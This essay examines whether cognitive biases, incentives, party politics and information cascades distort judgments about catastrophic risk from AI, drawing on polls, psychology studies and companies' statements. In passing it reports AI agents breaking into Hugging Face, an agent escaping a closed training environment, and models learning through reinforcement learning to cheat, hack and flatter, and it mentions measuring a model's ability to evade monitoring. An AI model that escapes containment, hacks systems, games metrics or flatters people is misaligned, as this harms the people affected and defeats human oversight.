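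### Numbers that are hard to feel

Scope insensitivity is the tendency to respond in much the same way to problems of very different sizes. In a 1993 study that Yudkowsky describes, three groups said how much extra tax they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The groups averaged $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. The usual explanation is that people picture one exhausted bird covered in oil, and this image determines how much they offer.

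Other researchers have found the same pattern. People in four western US states offered only 28% more to protect all 57 local wilderness areas than to protect a single one. Critch thought the effect reliable enough to include in his list. If it applies to AI, the death of everyone will not feel thousands of times worse than the death of a few million people.

Scope insensitivity affects how much people care about a catastrophe, not necessarily how likely they think it is. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, 27% said that humanity would likely go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Scope insensitivity could explain the gap. Or perhaps many of these voters, like those who named December 2012, didn't really believe their answer.

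Insensitivity to numbers can also lead people to worry too much. In another study that Yudkowsky cites, people said what they would pay to avoid a risk from chlorinated drinking water. They offered $3.78 to avoid a risk of 0.004 deaths a year per 1,000 people. For a risk of 2.43 deaths, about 600 times as large, they offered $15.23, only four times as much. They may have offered too little for the large risk or too much for the small one. Similarly, someone who is equally frightened by a 0.01% chance of AI catastrophe and a 10% chance could be overreacting to the 0.01% chance.

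People also tend to greatly underestimate exponential growth, an error called exponential growth bias. A quantity that doubles every year is 32 times as large after five years and 1,024 times as large after ten. In experiments that Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published in 1975, people continued a series of rapidly growing numbers. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give less than a tenth of the correct figure, and explaining exponential growth to them did not improve their answers.

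Someone with this bias will underestimate future AI if its abilities keep growing exponentially, but correcting the bias doesn't show whether that growth will continue. Davies and Roy-Stang describe the opposite mistake, in which people assume a period of rapid growth will continue and miss the signs of a plateau. Growth is also relevant only to the capability step in the case for concern, since a person could predict the abilities of future systems perfectly and still expect those systems to be safe.

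### Optimism and control

Optimism bias, the tendency to think that bad things are more likely to happen to other people, appeared repeatedly during the Covid-19 pandemic. In *Motivational factors were more important than perceived risk or optimism*, people rated the risk to others 0.42 standard deviations above the risk to themselves, a medium-sized difference. In *When thinking you are better leads to feeling worse*, participants rated their own chance of infection at 33 on average and their peers' at 42. Opinions about AI and work show a similar gap. According to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Americans expected AI to cause job losses, but workers did not think their own jobs would disappear.

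Critch applied the idea of optimism bias to AI developers, who might think their own system safer than everyone else's. He listed the bias among effects that replicate well, but a pattern can replicate without being a bias. Suppose 10 people in a group of 100 have a 50% chance of getting a disease and the other 90 have a 1% chance. The average risk is 5.9%, so 90 people can truthfully say that their risk is below average. A questionnaire that recorded only "above" or "below" would make the group look very optimistic, although nobody had made a mistake.

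In *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017) reported five studies that controlled for statistical problems of this kind and found no optimism bias. In two of them, people overestimated the chance of severe outcomes compared with neutral ones. If that also happens with AI, the severity of extinction would raise people's estimates of its probability.

A bias in how people compare their own risk with other people's would in any case have little bearing on fear of extinction, which would kill everyone. The pandemic study that found a nine-point gap for the risk of infection found no gap for the risk of dying once infected, which participants put at about 11 both for themselves and for their peers.

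The illusion of control, the tendency to overestimate one's influence over events, applies to AI more directly. Ellen Langer, who introduced the term in 1975, sold lottery tickets to office workers and later asked how much they would sell them for. People who had picked their own ticket wanted $8.67 on average, while those whose ticket she had chosen wanted $1.96, even though choosing a ticket does not improve its chances. Critch, who cites a later analysis of 53 experiments on the illusion, thought it highly relevant because the danger that worries him is a loss of control, which developers may fail to notice if they feel in charge.

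The closest thing to a test on AI is *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* (2025), an international survey of 543 people. Those who felt in control of their lives had more positive attitudes to AI, partly because they scored higher on "AI pessimism aversion", which the researchers define as an overly optimistic view of AI that neglects its dangers. But these scores overlapped heavily with simple ratings of how positive or negative people felt about AI, so the survey doesn't establish whether those who felt in control liked AI more than the facts justify.

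Two other effects on Critch's list concern people who work on a system every day. People tend to like things more as they encounter them more often, a result that held across 208 experiments. Teams also tend to keep investing in a failing plan, and software teams seem especially prone to this. Developers could therefore come to trust a dangerous system because they know it well and have spent a year building it. But these effects can't fully explain how developers judge risk, because some of the most alarming estimates come from people who work at AI companies.

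A general feeling about a technology can affect several judgments at once. In experiments from 2000 that Yudkowsky describes, people who read that a technology such as nuclear power was riskier also came to see it as less beneficial, although they had learned nothing about its benefits. Time pressure strengthened the effect. Yudkowsky recalls that he once expected greater benefits from AI than from any other technology and had "not the least anxiety" about it. His worries grew only after working through the problems in detail. He says he began with a bias toward calm, but we can't tell from his account whether he later corrected it or overcorrected.

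### Personality and fear of AI

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, looked for links between personality and attitudes to AI. They recruited 402 American adults through the survey platform Prolific in June 2023, and half of them talked to a chatbot for at least ten minutes before answering the questions. Participants who were lonelier or more neurotic (more prone to anxiety and other negative emotions) had less favourable views of AI's large-scale impact. Those who were agreeable, felt socially competent or enjoyed using new technology had more favourable views. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* that most participants rejected statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world".

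The link with neuroticism has appeared in other studies. *Nursing Students' Personality Traits and Their Attitude toward Artificial Intelligence* found that more neurotic students had more negative attitudes. In *Personality, usage, and perceptions of AI in medical education*, neurotic medical students in China worried more about privacy and data security. Agreeableness was associated with favourable views of AI among the Chinese students but negative views among the nursing students. Neither study was about human extinction. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, which came closer to that subject, found that extraverted women were less likely to see ChatGPT as a danger to humanity. This contradicted earlier research on extraversion.

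Even if anxious people fear AI more, we can't tell from the correlation whether they or calmer people are misjudging the danger, since it only compares people with one another. A link with loneliness could also run in either direction. Lonely people might come to dislike AI, or people who find the future frightening might withdraw from others. Such correlations can leave most of the disagreement unexplained, because even a correlation of 0.3 would account for only 9% (0.3 squared) of the variation in people's views.

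People who enjoy technology don't necessarily understand it, so the result about technology doesn't show that people who understand AI have less to fear. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) describes a survey in which 5,154 adults judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Of the daily users, 82% said they understood the basics, but they scored 49% on average, compared with 48% for all respondents. People who have worked in technology are also about as concerned as adults in general. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 43% of people who had ever worked in technology were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all adults.

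### Which way do people err overall?

Nobody seems to have measured whether the errors that raise fear of AI outweigh those that lower it. Researchers studying causes of death could compare people's guesses with official records, but no such record exists for AI catastrophe. Polls measure how worried people are but not whether that worry is justified, and their results depend heavily on the question. In 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 American adults about AI ending the human race, while Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covered a potential threat to human survival.

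| Poll | Date | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 2023 | very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| Jain | May–June 2026 | likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Jain | May–June 2026 | AI is one of my two top issues | 6% |
| Quinnipiac University | September 2026 | concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73% |

A critic can quote the 73% to argue that the public is panicking, or the 6% to argue that it is complacent.

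Changes over time are more informative. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals with this concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Neither personality nor films seen decades earlier can explain much of such a large change in three years. Liberals and conservatives lived through the same advances in AI, so either liberals reacted too strongly, conservatives reacted too weakly, or both, but we can't tell which from these figures.

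Many people who fear AI may not be thinking about superintelligence. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) describes a survey of 1,770 adults in which 61% also thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. The two beliefs are compatible, because people could use a weaker AI to destroy humanity. But together they suggest that many frightened people do not fear the superintelligence that worries Yudkowsky, so a bias in the public's fear would not necessarily affect the argument about superintelligence.

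Experts' concern about AI varies with their knowledge of the arguments as well as their temperament. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind the argument about power. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas, and some of them might worry more if they knew the argument. But people who already take the danger seriously are more likely to read about it. At Harvard, the only self-described experts who changed their estimates lowered them.

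Researchers could test whether biases raise or lower fear of AI on balance without knowing the true risk. Davies and Roy-Stang suggest giving people articles that cite either fictional or real examples of AI problems, then comparing their judgments. A larger experiment could randomly assign experts to training against a single bias or to no training. One group might practise separating evidence from ideas they got from films, and another might practise extending exponential trends. Differences between the groups' later estimates of AI catastrophe would show how much each bias had raised or lowered them. It would be hard to design training that corrected a bias without also arguing for a conclusion about AI.

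## Do money, career and politics bend judgment on either side?

Money, career and politics could help explain why well-informed people disagree about AI, because they push people in different directions depending on what they stand to gain. Other sources of bias, such as frightening films and misjudging exponential growth, can affect anyone. Money, career and politics work through motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants for reasons other than its truth.

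In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) reviewed experiments on how people's wishes affect their reasoning and found that people can't simply believe whatever they like. They try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and the bias enters when they search their memories for material. A student who wants to succeed at university may recall more of her past successes than her failures, then come up with reasons why her personality suits academic life. She feels objective because she doesn't notice that she also knows enough to argue the opposite.

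Kunda describes a study in which people read research on caffeine and a disease. Those with a reason to dislike the conclusion, such as heavy caffeine users who read that caffeine promoted the disease, were less persuaded and thought the methods less sound. But they could still tell the stronger parts of the research from the weaker ones. If the same holds for AI, people's wishes should affect their judgment least where the evidence is strong, as with a documented break-in, and most where it is thin, as with the behaviour of systems that nobody has built.

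The psychologist Thomas Gilovich wrote in 1991 that people ask "Can I believe this?" when they want to believe a claim and "Must I believe this?" when they don't. They can nearly always find some support for a claim they welcome, and nearly all evidence for an unwelcome one has some flaw that lets them reject it.

The stricter question can improve people's reasoning, as Dawson, Gilovich and Regan found in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*. They gave 44 Cornell students a questionnaire that classed each as having either strong, changeable emotions or mild, steady ones. The students then tested a claim that everyone of one type in a study had died early. They saw four cards, each showing one person's type on one side and whether that person died early or late on the other. The visible sides read "low" (for mild emotions), "high", "early death" and "late death".

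To test whether everyone in the "low" group died early, students had to turn over the "low" card and the "late death" card, since only those two could reveal an exception. People usually overlook the second card. When the claim implied that they themselves would die early, 46% of students chose both correct cards, compared with 10% when it was about the other group.

A sceptic who hates the idea of extinction may find real flaws in the argument that AI could cause it, and a safety researcher who distrusts an AI company may find real flaws in its reassuring test results. Both are less likely to look for exceptions to the claims they welcome.

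Wanting to be accurate can also reduce bias. Kunda reports that people who expect to justify their judgments to others are less prone to several biases, but only if they know this before they see the evidence. Someone who settled on a view of AI years before having to defend it in public may benefit little from that expectation.

### Does skill with numbers protect people?

Many people on both sides of the AI dispute are good at mathematics, which might seem to make them harder to mislead. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* by asking people to work out from a set of figures whether something had been effective. For example, 200 of 300 patients who used a cream might get better, along with 80 of 100 who did not use it. More users than non-users recovered, but the recovery rate was 67% for users and 80% for non-users, so the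 cream seems to have done harm.

In one experiment, participants with strong numerical skills did much better than the rest at interpreting figures from a study of a skin-rash treatment. When the researchers presented the same figures as the results of a gun ban, answers became less accurate and split along political lines, most widely among the most numerate. The researchers concluded that these participants used their skill selectively, to reach the answer that suited their political group.

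That last result has not held up well. *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* found motivated reasoning in general but no sign that numerate people were more prone to it. According to *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024), a 2023 study by Stagnaro and colleagues took account of objections to earlier replications and still found no such effect. Skill with numbers is therefore no guarantee against motivated reasoning, but there is little reason to think it makes people more prone to it. None of these experiments used evidence about AI.

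### Who gains from which belief?

In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Kahan also warns that it is circular to explain a belief by its usefulness to the believer when the only evidence is that the belief is useful. A list of incentives can't show that any of them influenced anyone, but it can suggest where to look for evidence.

| Group | Reasons to see little danger | Reasons to see great danger |
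|---|---|---|
| Owners and staff of AI companies | Their income depends on continued development | Warnings make their products sound powerful and may lead to rules that burden rivals |
| Safety researchers and campaigners | Some of them work for AI companies | They depend on funders who share their concern |
| Academics, writers and artists | A feeble technology is less of a threat to their work | A serious charge against AI helps those who want to restrict it |

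Members of all three groups have incentives in both directions, so a critic could use money or status to explain almost any opinion they hold. Financial interest alone predicts very little. Dario Amodei, who runs an AI company, takes the danger seriously, while Marc Andreessen, who invests in technology, dismisses it.

It may be more useful to ask which combination of beliefs would suit someone. A person building advanced AI has an obvious reason to hope that it is safe. But if he already thinks it dangerous, the most comfortable further belief is that nobody can stop it, because then he may as well build it himself and try to do it well. OpenAI's leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued along these lines in 2023 in *Governance of superintelligence*. They called it "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop the creation of superintelligence and concluded that "we have to get it right".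 They gave reasons that anyone can check, including falling costs and a growing number of developers. Still, this conclusion suited people in their position, so a reader might want confirmation from someone who would lose money if it were true.

Safety groups, by contrast, would struggle to raise money if their donors decided that superintelligence was harmless. One such group is the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, which called in July 2026 for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). But donors also choose people who were worried before anyone paid them. To show that the money influenced their judgment, a critic would need to find that their risk estimates rose after they received it, or that they ignored reassuring evidence that unpaid people accepted.

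Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, a group of faculty and students that includes the philosopher Joshua May, wrote an essay about the incentives of academics, writers and artists. They discount the enthusiasm of AI executives, who have probably "drunk their own Kool-Aid". But they also argue that people whose income and status AI threatens have become too ready to accept weak arguments against it. Commentators earn attention by supplying those arguments, and people who disagree with them can lose friends. The essay also quotes the psychologist Paul Bloom, who compares asking academics about ChatGPT to asking taxi drivers about Uber.

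Kumar and colleagues answer the arguments separately rather than treating these motives as a refutation. On the environment, for example, they estimate that a year of heavy chatbot use produces about 11 kg of carbon dioxide, compared with about 14 tonnes for the average American. They also acknowledge that professors have expert knowledge of the institutions AI may be damaging, so their position could improve their judgment as well as bias it.

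The essay is weaker as an explanation of scepticism about catastrophe. It targets the claims that chatbots are unreliable, that they ruin the environment and that companies built them on theft, but it lists mass death and human extinction among the concerns worth taking seriously. Resentment of AI could also push an illustrator towards either view of catastrophe. She may insist that AI is useless, which would make it hard to see as a threat to humanity, or she may welcome any argument for banning it, including the argument that it threatens humanity.

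### Are the warnings marketing?

Some critics think AI companies warn about their products in order to sell them. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, calls the practice "doom trolling". Moneywise's *What's 'doom trolling'* reports that he accuses companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI of solemnly describing the harm their models will do while acting as if they could not prevent it.

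Others quoted by Moneywise suggest how warning about AI could pay. Matt Aubin, a technology investigator, says that if AI threatens civilisation, only a few large companies will seem trustworthy enough to build it, which keeps out smaller competitors. Chongwei Chen, who runs a software company, says he has seen executives describe their posts about AI safety as "investor catnip". That is direct evidence of a motive, but it is one man's account of unnamed people.

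If commercial interest explains warnings about AI catastrophe, we would expect companies to issue them when they need money, to lose little by doing so, and to use them to support rules that hurt their competitors. We would also expect most warnings to come from people with something to sell.

The timing of some warnings is consistent with a financial motive. Altman called for global supervision of AI while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of more than $100 billion and considering a stock market listing, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years*. Hubinger's warning came shortly before Anthropic's listing. But AI companies raise money so often that a sincere warning would probably coincide with some financial event too.

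The evidence is mixed on whether OpenAI supports regulation to protect itself from competitors. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*, the company's leaders asked governments in 2023 not to hold far less powerful systems to standards similar to those for the systems that worried them. Such rules would have exempted most small companies, and OpenAI would have been among the first to face them. But a small company that later caught up would also have had to meet them, after OpenAI had had years to establish itself. Critics also make the opposite accusation, that OpenAI wants hardly any rules, and Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reports that some called its policy ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

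The marketing theory is weakest at explaining who gives the warnings. It could explain why companies repeat the argument, but not where the argument came from. Yudkowsky was writing about catastrophic risk from AI in 2006, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. The AI Futures Project wants a delay that would hurt every company trying to build superintelligence. These people have books to sell or donors to please, but they gain nothing from making a company's chatbot sound powerful.

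Acts that require personal sacrifice are better evidence of sincerity than statements. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic before publishing his warning. Acemoglu (2026), in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, writes that after the break-ins of that summer, safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic either announced they were leaving or conceded that the race was irresponsible. Someone who resigns gives up a salary and no longer has a duty to promote the company, but could still profit from its success by keeping shares. A resignation is therefore stronger evidence when the person gives up the shares too.

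Companies have also made some commercial sacrifices. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents compromised Hugging Face. In a statement that is hard to read as product promotion, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

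But a company might pause just to fix its security. Suppose a company worried about catastrophe would pause after such a break-in with probability 0.3, and an unworried one with probability 0.2. The pause would then make the odds that the company was worried only 1.5 times higher. Withholding a finished model is also ambiguous, because the company loses sales but lets everyone know that it has built something too powerful to release. The longer it withholds the model while competitors sell similar ones, the less this looks like advertising.

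Acemoglu says that Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google joined calls to "pace" AI in response to bad publicity. On his account, they were protecting their reputations rather than advertising or acting purely out of sincere concern. He also points out that their interests differ sharply from those of American workers and people in poorer countries, so even a sincere effort to prevent rogue superintelligence could leave other harms unaddressed.

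Sincerity doesn't rule out bias either. Kumar and colleagues do not think the executives are necessarily lying. A founder may honestly believe he is building the most important and dangerous technology in history, partly because this belief makes his own work seem important. Resigning or accepting an expensive pause would show that he means what he says, but he could still have reached the belief through motivated reasoning.

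### The proposal for limits

In November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. In the same post, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes a plan in which AI companies would agree on a series of thresholds and pass each one only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, which is very different from OpenAI's position in 2023.

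They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-ten probability has a perplexity of 10, as though it were choosing at random among ten words. If that probability rises to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. Pachocki had proposed the measure a week earlier and published OpenAI's scores.

A sincere company would have good reason to make this proposal, because less careful competitors would overtake it if it slowed down alone. Altman and Brockman say that in September OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a closed training environment. But a company concerned only with its image could have made the same proposal, because the proposal included no first limit, no one to check compliance and no penalty for breaking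 the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as the post, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. A stronger sign of sincerity would be a specific limit that OpenAI's next model was likely to reach, with an outsider to enforce it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea, offered to work on shared measures and published Anthropic's own curve. He agreed that AI must not improve itself without human oversight, but objected to relying on perplexity because it measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which rewards teach the model to solve problems and write code.

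The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 predicted text almost equally well but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of ability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit based on prediction would have stopped the less capable model first. Kaplan said a company could also very easily make its prediction score look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. He wanted them to track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

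Kaplan works for Anthropic, a competitor, and may have been looking for faults, like the Cornell students who wanted to disprove an unpleasant claim. His figures could still be right, but this is a reason to check them against a measure that Anthropic did not design. Some of what he says also reflects badly on Anthropic. The company has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and he says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Two months earlier, Acemoglu, who has no AI model to sell, had blamed reinforcement learning for teaching models to cheat and flatter.

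### Does fear of AI follow party lines?

Political loyalty could influence far more people than owning shares in an AI company does. The clearest recent evidence is about jobs and prices. For a study in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada on how AI would affect consumer prices, product quality and employment, and whether it would help workers or replace them. Dolan (2026) describes the study in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*.

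The researchers then grouped people statistically by patterns in their answers and found four sets of beliefs. People who saw AI as a threat to workers and consumers preferred policies that would delay or stop job losses, such as heavy regulation or bans. Optimists preferred help with adapting, such as retraining. These views lined up with people's existing political preferences, and the researchers warned that politicians could easily exploit the division.

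This doesn't show that people also divide by party over extinction. Someone could expect AI to destroy millions of jobs without thinking it will kill anyone, or expect it to make everyone rich and then escape human control. Even on jobs, the party divide doesn't show that loyalty has distorted anyone's judgment. People with different values may want different policies while agreeing on the facts, and people in different occupations may correctly expect different effects on their own work.

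The YouGov polls do point to a growing gap between liberals and conservatives, though not between the parties, in worry about extinction itself. Only liberals became more worried after 2023.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that the gap may have arisen because hostility to large technology companies grew in 2024 and 2025, as many of their chief executives aligned themselves with Donald Trump, and opposing AI became a way to signal political identity. If this explains the gap, liberals who dislike those executives should have become more worried about AI than liberals who don't, even when both groups had read the same news about it. The poll figures can't separate that effect from a difference in what liberals and conservatives had read.

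## Does agreement inside the AI safety community count as evidence?

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, campaigners and funders who work to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Nearly all of them think the danger is serious, and a newcomer may take their agreement as a reason to think so too. Their agreement is strong evidence if each of them studied the evidence independently and reached the same conclusion, but it may be worth little more than the opinions of a few early members if most of the others followed those few.

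Economists call the second case an information cascade. Successive people copy earlier judgments instead of using their own evidence, so agreement grows without new evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that this can happen even when everyone reasons well and nobody cares about fitting in. Patients waiting for a transplant have refused good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue refused them, which may lead to deaths.

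### Three people in a queue

In the simplest version of the model, people choose in turn between two answers, such as "AI is a serious danger" and "it is not". Both answers start out equally likely to be right. Each person can see what earlier people chose, but not why, and has one private piece of evidence. Suppose this evidence points to the right answer 70% of the time. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) calls the first three people Ann, Bob and Carol.

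Ann has only her own evidence, so she follows it. Everyone after her can tell from her choice what her evidence was.

Bob therefore has two pieces of evidence, Ann's and his own. If they agree, he makes the same choice as Ann. If they conflict, they cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Suppose Ann and Bob have both chosen "danger". Carol knows that Ann's evidence pointed to danger and that Bob's probably did, although he may have tossed a coin. Their choices make danger about 75% likely. If Carol's own evidence points to safety, the probability falls only to 57%, so she still chooses "danger". Because she would choose it whatever her evidence was, the fourth person learns nothing from her choice. That person is then in the same position as Carol, and so is everyone after that.

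If Ann and Bob choose differently, their choices cancel out and Carol is in the same position Ann was. This happens 21% of the time. The first two people start a cascade toward the right answer in 59.5% of cases and toward the wrong answer in 19.5%. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is about 1 in 2,400. In the long run, the crowd settles on the right answer 75% of the time (0.595 ÷ 0.79).

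A thousand people who agree in this way are right only slightly more often than Ann was on her own. A majority vote of three people who each followed their own evidence would be right more often, 78% of the time, and a vote of eleven would be right 92% of the time.

The table applies these figures to an outsider who starts with a 5% estimate that AI is a serious danger:

| What the outsider learns | Odds of danger multiply by | New estimate |
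|---|---|---|
| One person, judging alone, sees danger | 2.3 | 11% |
| A thousand people in a cascade see danger | 3.1 | 14% |
| Three people, each judging alone, all see danger | 12.7 | 40% |

Agreement is even weaker evidence when a respected person speaks first. If Ann speaks first and everyone knows that her evidence is right 71% of the time and theirs only 70%, Bob and everyone after him will agree with her whatever their own evidence is. The whole crowd is then right only 71% of the time. As Bikhchandani and colleagues note, judges on the ancient Jewish high court, the Sanhedrin, voted in reverse order of seniority, so juniors voted before they knew what their elders thought.

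Cascades are also easy to break. People in one know that it rests on little evidence, so even a small amount of new public information can change their minds. If the AI safety community's concern were a pure cascade, we would expect a few reassuring results to reverse it.

The model only partly fits the AI debate. Cascades form when people see one another's choices but not their evidence, and when they have few answers to choose from. People worried about AI publish long arguments that anyone can check, and they state their views as percentages, which can reflect even weak private evidence. Both habits make a cascade less likely. But signing a statement or changing careers is a yes-or-no choice, and someone who makes it without reading the arguments is in much the same position as Carol.

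### Borrowed estimates

Deferring to someone who knows more is often sensible. Most people don't have time to work out when advanced AI will arrive, and a non-specialist who follows a good forecaster will probably do better than one who guesses. Deference becomes a problem when other people count the borrowed estimate as a new one. If ten people put the risk at 30% but nine of them took the figure from the tenth, a survey of all ten contains only one independent estimate.

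*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a post by a member of the community, asks people who give a date for advanced AI to say whose estimate they are using, and suggests doing the same for p(doom). The post advertised a survey, which 91 users of two community forums answered in October 2022. When asked whose AI timelines they relied on, they most often named themselves or Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had built a well-known forecasting model. Each of these two answers was at least twice as common as any other. The next most common answers were mostly four other people, including Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

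Many respondents said they had thought about the question for themselves, but people in a community that admires independent thinking may not like to admit to borrowing an opinion, even anonymously. The respondents also volunteered, so the results don't show how common deference is in the community as a whole. The results do suggest that a mistake by Cotra could have spread to many other people's estimates.

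Some members try to prevent this. In a note published with *Broad Timelines*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one forecaster says they usually give probabilities close to their own independent view "to avoid deference cascades". If they took other people's opinions into account, they would give a wider range of dates and a later median, but also a higher chance that advanced AI arrives very soon. The two views are difficult to separate for anyone who formed their own by talking to many others.

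### Who joins and who leaves

A group can also come to agree without anyone influencing anyone else. Suppose 1,000 researchers hear the case for concern, and 600 then put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 300 at 10% and 100 at 50%. If each person's chance of joining the AI safety community equals their estimate, then on average 6 people from the first group join, 30 from the second and 50 from the third. The median estimate is 1% among all 1,000 researchers, but 50% among the 86 who join.

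People who later decide that the danger is small tend to leave for other work, which further raises the members' average estimate of it. The members may still be right. Volcanologists presumably worry about eruptions more than most people do, and they know more about them. But the members' average estimate depends so heavily on who joined that an outsider learns little from it about AI.

Selection affects arguments as well as people. Someone who finds the case for concern convincing may spend years improving it and answering objections, while someone who finds it absurd will usually write a short rebuttal, if anything, and go back to other work. An outsider who compares the two sides' writings may therefore find the concerned side better prepared, whether or not it is right. Similarly, people who read a lot of religious apologetics may conclude that believers can answer every objection.

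The clearest recent evidence of opinion inside the community comes from the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only event for leading figures in the field. Before the February 2026 meeting, attendees estimated the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%. The question did not mention AI, so the estimates also cover other causes, such as nuclear war.

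The lowest answer at the summit was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that this was also the median answer when AI researchers were asked in 2023 to estimate the risk of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI. The questions differed, but the least worried person at the summit apparently gave about the same figure as a typical researcher in the wider field. The organisers warned that their sample probably leaned toward people who had already decided that these risks deserved their attention.

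A critic complained more sharply that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain views, then recommended memos in which prominent members of the community argued for more work on the danger that a small group of people could use AI to seize power. In the survey, 73% of respondents wanted more resources for work on this danger. The organisers replied that attendees' own votes soon determined which memos appeared first, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. The survey results don't show who was right, because the survey did not record what each person had read. The organisers could have avoided this problem by collecting answers before sending out any memos.

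### Does talking together make people more extreme?

Like-minded people who discuss a subject tend to move further in the direction they already leaned, an effect called group polarisation. Suppose five friends are all slightly worried about AI, and each knows one argument for worrying that the others haven't heard. After they talk, they all know five arguments and are all more worried. None of them has reasoned badly, but five sceptics could have become less worried in the same way. People may also adopt a stronger position because they want the group's approval.

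The March 2026 Harvard event, where the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, offers a limited view of this process. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He then talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, who raised objections he had collected beforehand. One was that language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. Soares also co-wrote the study of the event's effect, so he helped measure his own persuasiveness.

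About half of the roughly 180 attendees completed the survey both before and after. The median overstates the change, because participants chose from seven ranges and a move of one range was enough to shift it by 20 points. The mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 gave the same answer both times.

People who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates the most, raising them by 12 points on average, and their confidence also increased more than anyone else's. As a group, the self-described experts lowered their estimates slightly, but only two of the ten changed their answers, which could easily be chance.

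The audience as a whole moved further in the direction it already leaned, as group polarisation would predict. But familiarity with the subject predicted who would move, while starting estimates did not. This looks more like a response to the speaker than like worried people making one another more worried. Some attendees may also have felt pressure to agree with a talk they had chosen to attend. A second event, with an equally skilled sceptic speaking to a similar audience, would show how much the result depended on the speaker.

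The study also bears on selection. People who already knew the arguments well began with much the same estimates as people who knew little, so familiarity alone had not made them more worried. But if newcomers usually learn about the subject from someone like Soares, the first large change in their estimates will usually be upward, and some of those who change most may join the field.

### What members say is wrong with the community

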